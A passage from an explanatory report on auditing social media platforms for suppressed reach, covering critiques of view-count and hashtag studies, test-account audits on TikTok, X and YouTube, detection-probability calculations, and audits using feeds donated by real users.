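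Nieman Lab's recent analysis of links on X has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In April 2026, Laura Hazard Owen collected the latest 200 posts from each of 18 large accounts, according to Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026). Accounts that posted many links got little engagement, but the accounts that avoided links were three news aggregators, sometimes called "engagement-maxing" accounts, which differ from the BBC or Reuters in much more than their use of links. Owen also counted likes, comments and reposts rather than views, so the low figures could mean that readers saw the posts but did not react.

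Galeazzi and colleagues compared individual Twitter accounts, including 258 posts from the Russian state outlet RT and 553 from the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news site. RT's posts had a median of 0.007 views per follower, against 0.084 for the Kyiv Independent's, but readers of both reposted at similar rates. The researchers consider this strong support for the view that Twitter reduced RT's reach.

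Those 811 posts show a difference between the accounts, but they come from only two accounts. RT had been on Twitter since long before the war, so many of its followers may have stopped using the site, whereas the Kyiv Independent was founded in late 2021. The EU had also sanctioned RT, so part of the gap could come from a block in EU countries, which would be suppression but not a penalty in the feed's ranking.

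Donald Trump's median was about four times Kamala Harris's (0.13 against 0.03). Galeazzi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have favoured him, partly because a smaller share of his viewers reposted what they saw. But Trump's account had fewer than half as many posts in the data as Harris's (223 against 467), so each may have attracted more attention. With only one candidate on each side, no statistical test can separate the effect of the platform's treatment from the candidates' other differences.

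### The hashtag comparison of 2023

The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), one of the best-known claims of suppression on TikTok, compares numbers of posts rather than views. It counts the posts on TikTok and Instagram that carried each of sixty hashtags. The institute borrowed this method from TikTok. A month earlier, TikTok (2023) had called blunt hashtag comparisons "severely flawed", but then used one to answer claims that it was biased against Israel. TikTok pointed out that Instagram also had far more posts tagged #FreePalestine (5.7 million) than #standwithIsrael (214,000).

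The institute expected 1.5 to 2 posts on Instagram for each one on TikTok, based on the number of users. The table gives its main results, with the figures for the first two rows from Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics*:

| Hashtags about | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | 2.2 |
| US politics | 2.6 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
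| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Support for Kashmir's independence | 0.002 |

The institute saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

A hashtag total counts the videos people posted, not how often the platform showed them. If TikTok had left every #freetibet video online but kept them all out of every feed, the total would have stayed the same, at least until people gave up posting. A low total could equally mean that few TikTok users had posted about Tibet.

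The totals also covered each platform's whole lifetime. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute pointed out that Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had seven more years to accumulate posts. He also noted that American searches for "Tibet" peaked in April 2008 and December 2016. Only the second peak supports his argument, because Instagram did not exist during the first.

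The two platforms also have different users. Matzko noted that TikTok's users are younger. According to Semafor's *TikTok tells advertisers Israel is trending but not Palestine*, India blocks the app, while many people in majority-Muslim countries use it. These differences could affect the totals for Israel and Kashmir without any action by TikTok.

The institute gave no margin of error, and its own control group suggests the margin would have been wide. Reason found ratios for individual US political hashtags ranging from 0.6 for #Trump2024 to 19.4 for #Potus. The overall ratios for Uyghurs and Taiwan fall within that range, but Tibet's does not. The sixty hashtags are also not independent observations, because one post can carry several of them. The Kashmir result depends mostly on a single hashtag with more than 225 million posts, which one group could have inflated with automated accounts.

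None of this proves that TikTok treated these topics fairly. A better version of the study would count posts from the same months and countries on both platforms, then compare how many views each post received. Even then, the conclusion could depend on whether the auditor used the mean or the median. Radway and Edelson, in *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On*, collected a little over a week of TikTok videos and found a mean of about 11,500 views for pro-Palestinian videos and about 2,400 for pro-Israel ones. The median was higher for pro-Israel videos, at 565 views compared with 472, because a few pro-Palestinian videos with enormous audiences had raised that side's mean.

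Other researchers can no longer repeat the original comparison because TikTok removed the hashtag search that the Network Contagion Research Institute had used, as AP reported in *TikTok restricts tool used by researchers — and its critics — to assess content*. The institute complained that this made its findings "irreplicable" and switched to test accounts to see what TikTok showed new users. Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues (2025) also used new accounts in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs*.

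### A checklist for reach audits

Ibrahim and Girmay end with five rules for audits of this kind. They apply equally to reading someone else's audit.

1. **Analyse independent observations.** Calculate the design effect and the effective sample size before running any test on pooled data. If a report gives only the number of posts or readings, look for the number of accounts.

2. **State the unit, and match it to the suspected restriction.** If the auditor has chosen accounts from two sides, the account is the unit. If the platform may be restricting individual posts, analyse posts with a model that allows for the similarity between posts by the same account.

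3. **Adjust for account size, post age, language and region.** Do this before attributing a gap to politics. Check how views actually rise with followers, and compare posts at the same age. If one side posts almost entirely in a different language, the data may not be able to separate language from politics.

4. **Fix the analysis in advance and publish every reasonable version.** Ibrahim and Girmay ran 24 defensible analyses of their TikTok data, of which 19 gave a significant result, and the results did not all favour the same side. Someone free to pick one afterwards could have reported almost anything.

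5. **Report how large an effect the audit could have missed.** "No significant gap" means little without a confidence interval, preferably one that the auditor has converted into lost views. Save claims about what the platform caused for experiments in which the platform itself changes the ranking for randomly chosen users.

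## Audits with test accounts

Public view counts cannot show which viewers a post failed to reach. An auditor can find out more by adding some viewers of their own, called test accounts or sock puppets, and recording what the platform shows them. Each test account would add a row to the table of Ana's viewers, and the auditor could read that row in full. The auditor also decides what each account follows and watches, which rules out many of the ordinary explanations that make view counts hard to compare.

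### Building accounts that differ in one trait

An audit starts from a question, which then determines what profiles to create and what they should do, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok. The question has to name a comparison. "Does X hide political posts?" is too vague to test. "Do accounts in Germany receive these 50 posts less often than accounts in the US?" is specific enough. The auditor then takes these steps:

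1. Fix the comparison, the outcome and the number of accounts before collecting anything.

2. Create accounts that are alike in all but one trait, and choose at random which account gets which version of it. Platforms pick up traits from many places, so this takes care. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave their accounts US language and time-zone settings, routed them through residential internet addresses in the US, and checked that their browsers did not leak the real location.

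3. Train the accounts, so that the platform has something to personalize. On X an auditor can do this by following chosen accounts, and on TikTok or YouTube by watching chosen videos for a set time. If the trait under test is political leaning, the training differs between groups and everything else stays the same.

4. Run several identical copies of each account, to measure how much feeds differ for no particular reason.

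5. Record every feed at the same times of day and to the same depth, noting each post's position.

6. Reduce each account's recordings to one figure, such as the share of the 50 posts it received, and compare accounts rather than posts.

### Why identical twins are necessary

Two accounts with the same profile and history do not get the same feed. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) planned three runs of each experiment from identical starting conditions because YouTube's recommendations vary even then.

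Suppose an auditor compares an account with a declared age of 17 and one with a declared age of 30, and finds that 47% of the posts in one feed are missing from the other. That looks like strong evidence of different treatment. But if two 17-year-old twins also differ in 45% of their posts, and so do two 30-year-old twins, very little of the gap is due to age:

$$\text{effect of age}=D_{17,30}-\frac{D_{17,17}+D_{30,30}}{2}=47\%-45\%=2\text{ points}$$

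Here $D$ is the average share of posts that differ between two accounts. To see whether chance could produce two points, the auditor can shuffle the ages among the accounts and recalculate, as in Ana's permutation test. The auditor has to reassign an age to each account rather than to each pair, because each account appears in many pairs.

The feeds of twin accounts can also diverge. If one account happens to receive a football video and likes it, the platform may send it more football, and after a week the two feeds may have little in common. An auditor can prevent this by having the accounts react to nothing, but then they behave less like people.

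### Partisan videos on TikTok in the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok treated Democratic and Republican viewers alike. Each week from 30 April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone. They used software to make each phone appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia, and routed its internet traffic through a server matching that location. Nine accounts got Democratic training, nine got Republican training, and three in Georgia got none.

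In training, each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, for a minute each. The team had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes. After a day's pause, each account watched ten recommended videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each, for the rest of its week.

In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, only 323 of the 567 runs lasted long enough to use. TikTok suspended some accounts, and some phones lost their connection. The Texas accounts went offline for a stretch in July and August when nobody was available to fix them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched accounts with opposite training from the same state and week, and counted the same number of recommendations for each.

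The 323 accounts received 284,093 recommendations. Three AI models classified the 40,264 different videos that had English transcripts. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, and Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content that favoured the other side. These appear to be percentage points, because the paper's more detailed rates differ by a factor of two:

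| Recommended videos | Democratic-trained accounts | Republican-trained accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from attacks. Democratic-trained accounts were not much more likely to see praise of Republicans than Republican-trained accounts were to see praise of Democrats.

Popularity does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers simulated 48 versions of a feed that chose videos only by public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and all of them skewed less Republican than the real feed. They estimated that a hidden factor would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares did together. One such factor could be how long people watch each video, which TikTok does not publish.

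A more serious objection is that the channels used for training differed in more than party. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may treat an account that watches members of Congress as interested in politics in general, and show it videos from both sides. To test that, an auditor would need accounts that vary in their interest in politics as well as in party. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts with different interests during the same election.

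The audit is good evidence that new accounts trained this way got unequal feeds, but much weaker evidence that TikTok suppressed Democratic videos. The researchers recorded the videos each account received but had no list of the videos TikTok could have shown it. They say they cannot tell whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

### Follows alone, on X

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used a simpler kind of training, with 120 X accounts in four groups of 30. Left-leaning accounts followed ten news outlets and four Democratic politicians or party accounts, and right-leaning accounts followed the Republican equivalents. Balanced accounts followed outlets close to the centre and both presidential candidates, and neutral accounts followed nobody. None of the accounts liked, clicked or replied, which kept them from drifting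 from their starting profiles.

A program recorded each For You feed four times a day from 2 October to 19 November 2024, collecting 500 to 700 posts each time and 9.79 million in all. The researchers then looked at posts by authors whom the account did not follow. They gave posts near the top of the feed more weight, since people are more likely to see them. For neutral accounts, the weight of a post at position $r$ was

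$$p(r)=1.009\,e^{-0.0120\,r}$$

A post in 100th place counted about 30% as much as a post in first place. This weighting is useful for studying suppression because a post that moves down the feed counts as a partial loss.

Among the 20 authors whom X recommended most to neutral accounts, right-leaning authors had 30% of the weighted exposure and left-leaning authors had 13%. In the feeds of partisan accounts, prominent like-minded authors appeared over 50% more than in the feeds of balanced accounts, and authors from the other side appeared less.

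Calling those reductions suppression would be a mistake. Elon Musk was among the authors whose exposure fell most among left-leaning accounts, and X is unlikely to have been suppressing its owner. The simpler explanation is that X used each account's follows to guess what it would like. The neutral accounts avoid that problem, but the study doesn't estimate how much right-leaning content they would have received from a feed without X's ranking. Right-leaning authors may have posted more, or drawn more reactions, in the weeks around the election.

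The measure of change is also insensitive to small authors. Ye and colleagues compared average weighted appearances per 1,000 posts, $E$, between left-leaning and balanced accounts:

$$a=\frac{E_{\text{left}}+1}{E_{\text{balanced}}+1}-1$$

Adding 1 keeps the ratio from becoming huge when an author rarely appears. But if someone like Ana had a score of 0.1 among balanced accounts and vanished from left-leaning ones, $a$ would be only −9%. For an author with a score of 10, the same disappearance would give −91%.

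Both election audits avoid the error of treating every post as independent. Ibrahim and Girmay note that Ye and colleagues combined each account's exposures before testing, and that the TikTok team's tests allowed for similarity within accounts and weeks.

### Separating YouTube's choices from the viewer's

A feed could be full of partisan videos because the recommender promotes them or because the user keeps choosing them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed "counterfactual bots" to separate these causes. They selected the real viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

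For each history, four test accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order. One of them then carried on with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed a rule: take YouTube's top suggestion beside the current video, take a random suggestion from that sidebar, or take a random video from the homepage. The researchers measured the viewer's own contribution as

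$$\text{preference}=\text{partisanship of the person's videos}-\text{partisanship of the rule-follower's videos}$$

On average, the accounts that played YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the account that followed the person's own choices. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. If anything, YouTube's recommender made what these people watched less partisan.

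YouTube was already recommending videos when the panel members built up their viewing histories, though, so some of what the formula counts as preference may be the effect of earlier recommendations. The researchers also squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days.

Suppression could also explain the result. If YouTube were demoting far-right channels, viewers would get a moderate feed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention YouTube's claim that changes in 2019 cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. The experiment measures the partisanship of everything an account watched, so it cannot distinguish a penalty on some channels from a general tendency to recommend popular mainstream ones.

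In a related experiment, accounts trained on far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. Training can wear off quickly, so an auditor needs to record feeds soon after it ends or continue it.

### More than a thousand accounts run by a language model

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) is that year's strongest audit and comes closest to changing one trait and nothing else. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. They wrote 14 fictional personas using census data and the Pew Research Center's categories of American political opinion. GPT-4o, a language model, read each post and decided whether the persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies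 or ignore it.

Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty presented the persona as written, and three more sets of 20 changed what X could see of its age, gender or location, using the birth date, display name and internet address. The instructions to the model stayed the same. If a persona was a 25-year-old woman, the model went on acting as one even on an account whose birth date made her 55. The researchers could then estimate how X responded to the trait itself:

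$$\Delta_\pi=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_1,\pi]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_0,\pi]$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome such as the share of political posts, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the two values of the trait, and $\pi$ is how the persona behaves. With real users, $\pi$ would change along with the trait, since 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds click on different things.

Changing a persona's age, gender or location made little difference on average, but the effects varied between personas by more than chance would explain. If a male name raises the share of political posts by four points for one persona and lowers it by four for another, the average effect is zero. An audit that reported only the average would miss both effects, and could miss personalized suppression for the same reason.

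The study does not reliably identify which personas X treated differently. It found roughly twice as many statistically significant effects for individual personas as chance would produce, so about half of them may be false alarms. The outcome measure, each account's For You feed minus its Following feed, could also hide some effects, because the accounts had chosen whom to follow from X's own suggestions. If X suggested different people to male and female personas, both feeds would change and the subtraction would remove part of the difference.

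Morosini and colleagues also compared the For You feed directly with the chronological Following feed. For You contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. For right-leaning personas, it also contained fewer left-leaning posts, which the researchers describe as suppression. The comparison measures exposure with and without the entire For You system, including its search for posts by people the account does not follow. The researchers acknowledge that it therefore cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

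### Tracking one known post

All four audits measured the mix of content in a feed. To test whether a platform suppresses a particular post or author, an auditor has to know what could have appeared.

An early version of the TikTok audit, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), tracked named channels. It found that 27% of the showings of Donald Trump's videos to test accounts went to Democratic-trained accounts, while only 15% of the showings of Kamala Harris's videos went to Republican-trained accounts. These percentages describe only which accounts received the videos TikTok showed, so Harris's 15% could have stayed the same even if TikTok had hidden half of her videos from everyone.

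The auditor therefore starts with a list of posts and makes each one eligible for every test account. The accounts should follow the author, use the post's language, meet any age limit and have no blocks or mutes. As in Ana's own checks, the auditor also needs a comparison post. Here it should come from an author who has a similar audience and whom every test account also follows.

Each account then opens its feed on schedule and records both posts' positions, scrolling further than most people would to distinguish a post at position 300 from one that never appears. If the platform offers a chronological feed, the accounts should check that too. A post that appears there but never in the ranked feed is available to the account, so it was lost in the ranked feed's fetching, filtering or ranking.

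Suppose an audit checks whether a suspect post and a comparison post reach each of 120 test accounts. Of these accounts, 40 receive both posts, 40 receive neither, 30 receive only the comparison post, and 10 receive only the suspect post. The suspect post has reached 42% of accounts and the comparison post 58%. Only the 40 accounts that receive exactly one post help to determine which post did better. If those accounts were independent and equally likely to receive either post, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

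Test accounts are not fully independent, because a post that goes viral rises in many feeds at once. The post suspected of being suppressed may also rank lower simply because it is less interesting than the post it is compared with. Using more accounts does not add comparisons if they all check the same two posts.

An auditor who can publish posts can solve both problems by writing, say, 20 pairs of posts and tossing a coin to decide which post in each pair contains the suspected word or link. This is Ana's randomized experiment, except that the auditor can inspect each viewer's account. If the post with the feature reaches fewer accounts in 15 of the 20 pairs, the p-value is about 4%. To find out whether the penalty applies only to some viewers, the auditor can test the same pairs on two groups of accounts that differ in one trait and compare the size of the gap in reach in each group.

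### The chance of catching suppression

Suppose a platform hides a post from a share $q$ of viewers, and an auditor has $k$ test accounts that are independent random draws from those viewers. Each account escapes the suppression with probability $1-q$. All of them escape with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the chance that it hits at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

The table gives this chance for three sets of test accounts: the 21 that the TikTok team ran at a time, the 120 that Ye and colleagues ran, and the 1,120 that Morosini and colleagues ran.

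| Share of viewers affected | 21 accounts | 120 accounts | 1,120 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 19% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 11% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected account, an auditor needs 299 accounts if the suppression affects 1% of viewers and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. An audit that finds no suppression also sets an upper limit on the share of viewers it is likely to affect. With 120 accounts, that limit is about 2.5%, because suppression that common would have had about a 95% chance of appearing in the audit.

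These are best-case figures because they assume the auditor recognizes suppression in every affected account. If the auditor recognizes it in only half of them, the 70% in the table drops to 45%. Accounts can also miss posts by chance. If each account has a 40% chance of receiving each post, a single follower like Dev would rarely miss ten in a row, but there is a 52% chance that at least one of 120 unaffected accounts will. With 20 posts, the chance of such a false alarm falls to 0.4%.

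The accounts' chances of being affected must also be independent, which depends on how the platform selects users. If it hides posts from a random 1% of users, 120 identical accounts will do. But when it targets a certain kind of user, identical accounts are either all affected or all unaffected, so 120 of them are no better than one. The auditor then needs many different profiles, but also needs accounts with matching profiles to measure noise. Using 60 profiles with two accounts each, instead of 120 different profiles, lowers the chance of catching suppression of 1% of profiles from 70% to 45%.

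### What test accounts cannot imitate

The TikTok accounts were a week old when the audit ended, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the earliest stage of using the app. A rule that depends on years of activity, or on whom a person has reported or argued with, would never apply to such an account. An account that sees few posts could also easily miss one that the platform had not suppressed. Morosini's accounts each recorded about 180 posts, roughly half of them from the For You feed, whereas Ye's each collected about 80,000.

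The accounts behaved unnaturally in every study. Real people do not watch every TikTok video for ten seconds regardless of interest, or load 600 posts on X without interacting with any. Language models make the reactions more varied, but Morosini's instructions pushed the model to take at least one action every five posts. The researchers argue that any bias in the model cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This holds reasonably well for the tests of age, gender and location, but not for the finding that For You favours right-leaning posts, which could depend on GPT-4o's predictions of what a conservative would like.

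Platforms also remove test accounts, whose use may break their terms and carry legal risk. The TikTok team had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but the study ended when TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November. Removals can also bias the results if accounts in one group are more likely to be removed. An auditor should report how many accounts each group lost, as Morosini and colleagues did. They found no sign that the losses differed between groups. A platform could also recognize a test account and leave it running with an unusually clean feed, which would be harder to notice than removal.

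Test accounts cannot detect suppression aimed at particular people, for a different reason. If X hid Ana's posts only from Dev, the formula would not apply, because none of the test accounts is Dev's, and adding more would not change that. An auditor could get closer by building several accounts that copy his follows and viewing history, much as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with their panel. If the copies received Ana's posts and Dev still did not, his follows and history would not explain the gap well. A rule attached to his account would become more likely, although a mute he had forgotten would have the same effect. To build the copies, the auditor would need Dev to share his records.

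## Audits with feeds donated by real users

To find out why none of Ana's posts reach Dev, an auditor needs to see Dev's feed. In data donation, users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. Unlike a test account, a donor's account has years of real activity, but the auditor can't control whom the donor follows or when the donor opens the app.

### Ways to record a feed

A donated record can reveal suppression only if it includes the posts the donor scrolled past. If it lists only likes and comments, an author missing from it may have appeared in the feed every day without getting a reaction.

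| Method | Includes posts the donor ignored? | Works in phone apps? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Yes | No | Everything the donor reads on a phone |
| Official data export | On some platforms | Yes | The platform decides what goes into the file |
| Screen recording | Yes | Yes | Posts that pass quickly, and errors in reading the images |

A browser extension reads the page as the site loads it. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a study of news on X, used one that logged each tweet as it loaded into the visible part of the donor's window, along with any like, comment or repost. An extension that logs everything on the page may also count posts that the donor never scrolled down to. If a donor reads X on both a computer and a phone, the extension records only what loads on the computer, so the donor will seem to have missed posts that appeared only on the phone.

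Extensions also fail when a site changes its layout, which platforms sometimes do for a few users as a test. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 18% of cases where someone had agreed to take part produced no usable recording, because of errors or because the person chose not to use the extension.

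An official export is a file that users download from the platform, usually under their right to access their own data. Most major platforms now offer one, according to *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023). TikTok's is unusually helpful because it lists the videos a user has seen, including those watched on a phone. It also covers months before the donor heard of the study, so taking part cannot have changed what the donor watched in that period.

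*SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, paid 100 TikTok users $15 each for about six months of viewing history, including when they watched each video and for how long. The histories contained 3.9 million different videos, an average of at least 39,000 per donor. The researchers could get details of only 2.65 million, partly because some of the others had since disappeared. Losing a third of the videos would be a serious problem in an audit of suppression, because videos that attract restrictions are probably also more likely to disappear. An auditor should look up each video as soon as the file arrives, and check whether the file distinguishes videos shown in the For You feed from those the user found through searches or profiles.

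With screen recording, the donor's phone captures video of its screen or takes a screenshot every few seconds, and software reads the names and text in the images. This works in almost any app and needs no help from the platform. But if the phone takes a screenshot every five seconds, a post that stays on screen for one second has a 20% chance of appearing in a screenshot.

### What could have appeared

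In the table of Ana's viewers, a donated feed supplies the 1s in one row but not the 0s. To fill in the 0s, the auditor needs a list of posts that could have appeared. The auditor can get this list by collecting everything published by the accounts the donor follows, recording a chronological feed at the same moment, or comparing authors whom the same donors follow.

A French research team used the first approach with Horus, a browser extension for recording Twitter feeds. Horus had 2,258 installations and 739 active users by January 2024, according to *Auditing the audits*, which tests audit methods on a simulated version of Twitter. For an audit in the spring of 2023, the team compared what 463 donors saw with what the accounts they followed had published:

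$$a(G)=\frac{\text{shown}_G/\text{published}_G}{\text{shown}_F/\text{published}_F}-1$$

Here $F$ is all the accounts a donor follows and $G$ is a group of those accounts. If Twitter showed a donor 10% of the posts by everyone they followed but only 5% of the posts by the news outlets among them, $a$ for news outlets would be −50%.

Posts by accounts with fewer than 576 followers appeared about twice as often as their share of published posts would predict, although the 95% interval was wide, from 35% to 183% more often. Posts by accounts that tweeted more than ten times a day appeared 22% less often than their share would predict.

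How often posts appeared also depended on the viewer. Among the 92 donors on the left or centre-left, posts by right-leaning accounts they followed appeared 31% less often than they would have in a proportional feed. But among 33 centre-right donors, posts by accounts that shared their politics appeared 24% less often, so Twitter was not simply showing everyone more posts from their own side.

Horus also found that posts with no likes appeared 88% less often than their share of posts would predict. This does not necessarily mean that Twitter penalized unpopular posts, because the team counted the likes weeks later, and a post that Twitter showed to few people had little chance to collect any.

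A list built from followed accounts leaves out posts from accounts the donor doesn't follow, which made up about 37% of the Horus donors' feeds. That share is larger on Facebook, where followed sources supplied only 30% to 40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022, according to Meta reports cited in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026).

Zaman and colleagues collected a very large set of posts that users could have seen, but did not collect the users' feeds. A research app recorded which public pages and groups 1,115 consenting American Facebook users followed, 251,220 in all. The researchers collected 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 from a random tenth of those pages and groups, and estimated that about 18% of the posts users could have seen were political. They conclude that a ranking change in 2018 raised the political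 share by making non-political posts less visible. Without the feeds, it is hard to tell whether those posts became less visible or pages published fewer of them.

### Two feeds from the same moment

Auditors who record a chronological feed alongside the ranked one don't have to collect every followed account's posts, and the comparison accounts for when the donor opened the app. Milli and colleagues recorded both feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. An extension recorded the top of each donor's ranked feed, behind an overlay that hid it from the donor, while the researchers requested the chronological feed from Twitter's API. Because some donors took part more than once, the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

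The researchers compared the first ten tweets in each feed. On average, only 2.35 of the ten appeared in both. The table shows how often some prominent accounts appeared across all the pairs:

| Account | Tweets in chronological feeds | Tweets in ranked feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 |
| CNN | 365 | 119 |
| The New York Times | 529 | 135 |
| Reuters | 532 | 14 |

News outlets probably fell so far because they post so often, according to Milli and colleagues. A chronological feed favours the accounts that post most, and news agencies post around the clock. Even if the ranked feed merely gave every followed account an equal number of places, Reuters would still lose most of its tweets, so we can't conclude that Twitter suppressed 97% of Reuters' reach.

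The result also depends on whether an auditor counts appearances or people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same feeds by counting how many donors each account reached. Because 77% of the donors leaned left, the study matched the 188 right-leaning donors with 188 similar left-leaning ones. The New York Times reached 56 of these 376 people in their chronological feeds and 23 in their ranked feeds, or 59% fewer. In the full sample, it made 74% fewer appearances in ranked feeds than in chronological ones.

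The two measures can change in opposite directions, so an auditor should report both. In one simulation in *Auditing the audits*, ranking increased how often far-left users saw tweets by politicians from a far-left party by 34%, but reduced the number of users who saw any of them by 10%.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, looked further down the two feeds. In the summer of 2023, 784 American X users ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their ranked and chronological feeds, and 599 did so at the end of the study about seven weeks later. After adjusting for differences between donors, the researchers found that posts by news outlets were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, conservative posts 20% and liberal posts 3%.

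Recording 100 posts is safer than recording ten, because ranking affects the top of a feed most. In the simulated Twitter, ranking reduced the variety of authors by 40% in the first ten tweets but by about 30% over sessions of realistic length (the median session among Horus donors was 30 tweets).

The platform influences even a chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned some users of the chronological feed to switch to the ranked one. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had not switched. Conversely, if X kept Ana out of ranked feeds for a year, she would gain fewer followers, and an audit that examined only her followers' feeds would miss that loss.

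### A worked example of the exposure ratio

An auditor can also compare two authors whom the same donors follow. Suppose 200 donors follow both A and B, who each publish 50 posts. Each author then has 10,000 donor-post pairs, which are chances for a donor to see a post. A's posts appear in 600 of these pairs and B's in 1,200. The exposure ratio is

$$R=\frac{600/10{,}000}{1{,}200/10{,}000}=\frac{6\%}{12\%}=0.5$$

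A's posts therefore had half the exposure of B's. If all the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.55. But they are not independent, because a donor who sees one of B's posts is more likely than other donors to see the next. For example, a small group of fans could produce the same totals:

| Donors | A's posts seen by each | B's posts seen by each | Total for A | Total for B |
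|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 ordinary followers | 3 | 3 | 540 | 540 |
| 20 fans of B | 3 | 33 | 60 | 660 |
| All 200 | | | 600 | 1,200 |

A bootstrap over donors gives a more realistic interval. A computer draws 200 donors at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Some draws include 12 fans and others 29, so the interval is more than twice as wide as the first one, running from about 0.41 to 0.63.

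Even the wider interval excludes 1, so chance does not explain the gap. But 180 of the 200 donors saw both authors equally often, and the whole gap comes from the other 20, who like B. A rule against A that applied to everyone would reduce A's exposure among ordinary followers too. The auditor should therefore look at each donor's counts before interpreting the total.

The studies of real feeds similarly treat the donor as the unit of analysis. Milli and colleagues averaged each donor's results for the two feeds before testing the difference. Gauthier and colleagues analysed more than 268,000 posts but grouped them by donor when calculating margins of error.

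One viral post may appear in many feeds, so the auditor should resample posts as well as donors. Even then, the audit compares only two authors, A and B. Comparing A with 20 similar authors would give stronger evidence. If the platform treated all 21 alike, A would have the lowest exposure only about 5% of the time.

### Innocent explanations for a low ratio

A may post late at night, when few donors are online. Auditors can test this with the chronological feeds. If A's posts appear in 900 pairs in those feeds and B's in 1,000, the ratio is 0.9. Dividing 0.5 by 0.9 gives 0.56, so timing explains only a small part of the gap.

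Donors may also have muted A, or read A's posts mainly on a phone that the extension cannot record. An auditor can ask donors to check their mute lists and say which devices they use. The comparison should cover the same dates for both authors, because platforms keep changing their software. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found differences that could mean TikTok had changed how much it varies the videos it shows new users.

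The hardest explanation to rule out is that A and B post different things. Efstratiou and colleagues studied 2,667 accounts that at least three of their 376 donors followed. Right-leaning accounts reached more donors in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's tweets were, whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted the account, and several other traits. Musk's replies and reposts were associated with an account reaching about 1.5 more donors.

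Left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with politically neutral ones after the same adjustments. Twitter may have treated them worse, but the traits in the analysis explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts, so other differences could also explain the loss.

The same analysis helps answer whether Twitter penalized links. Milli and colleagues found an average of 0.40 links per tweet in chronological feeds and 0.11 in ranked ones. News outlets post many links, so their losses could account for much of that difference. But Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for politics, verification and follower numbers and still found that accounts that posted more links lost reach. This is better evidence of a penalty than a comparison of public view counts, though it still can't distinguish a penalty from readers' lack of interest.

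### Who donates, and what they give away

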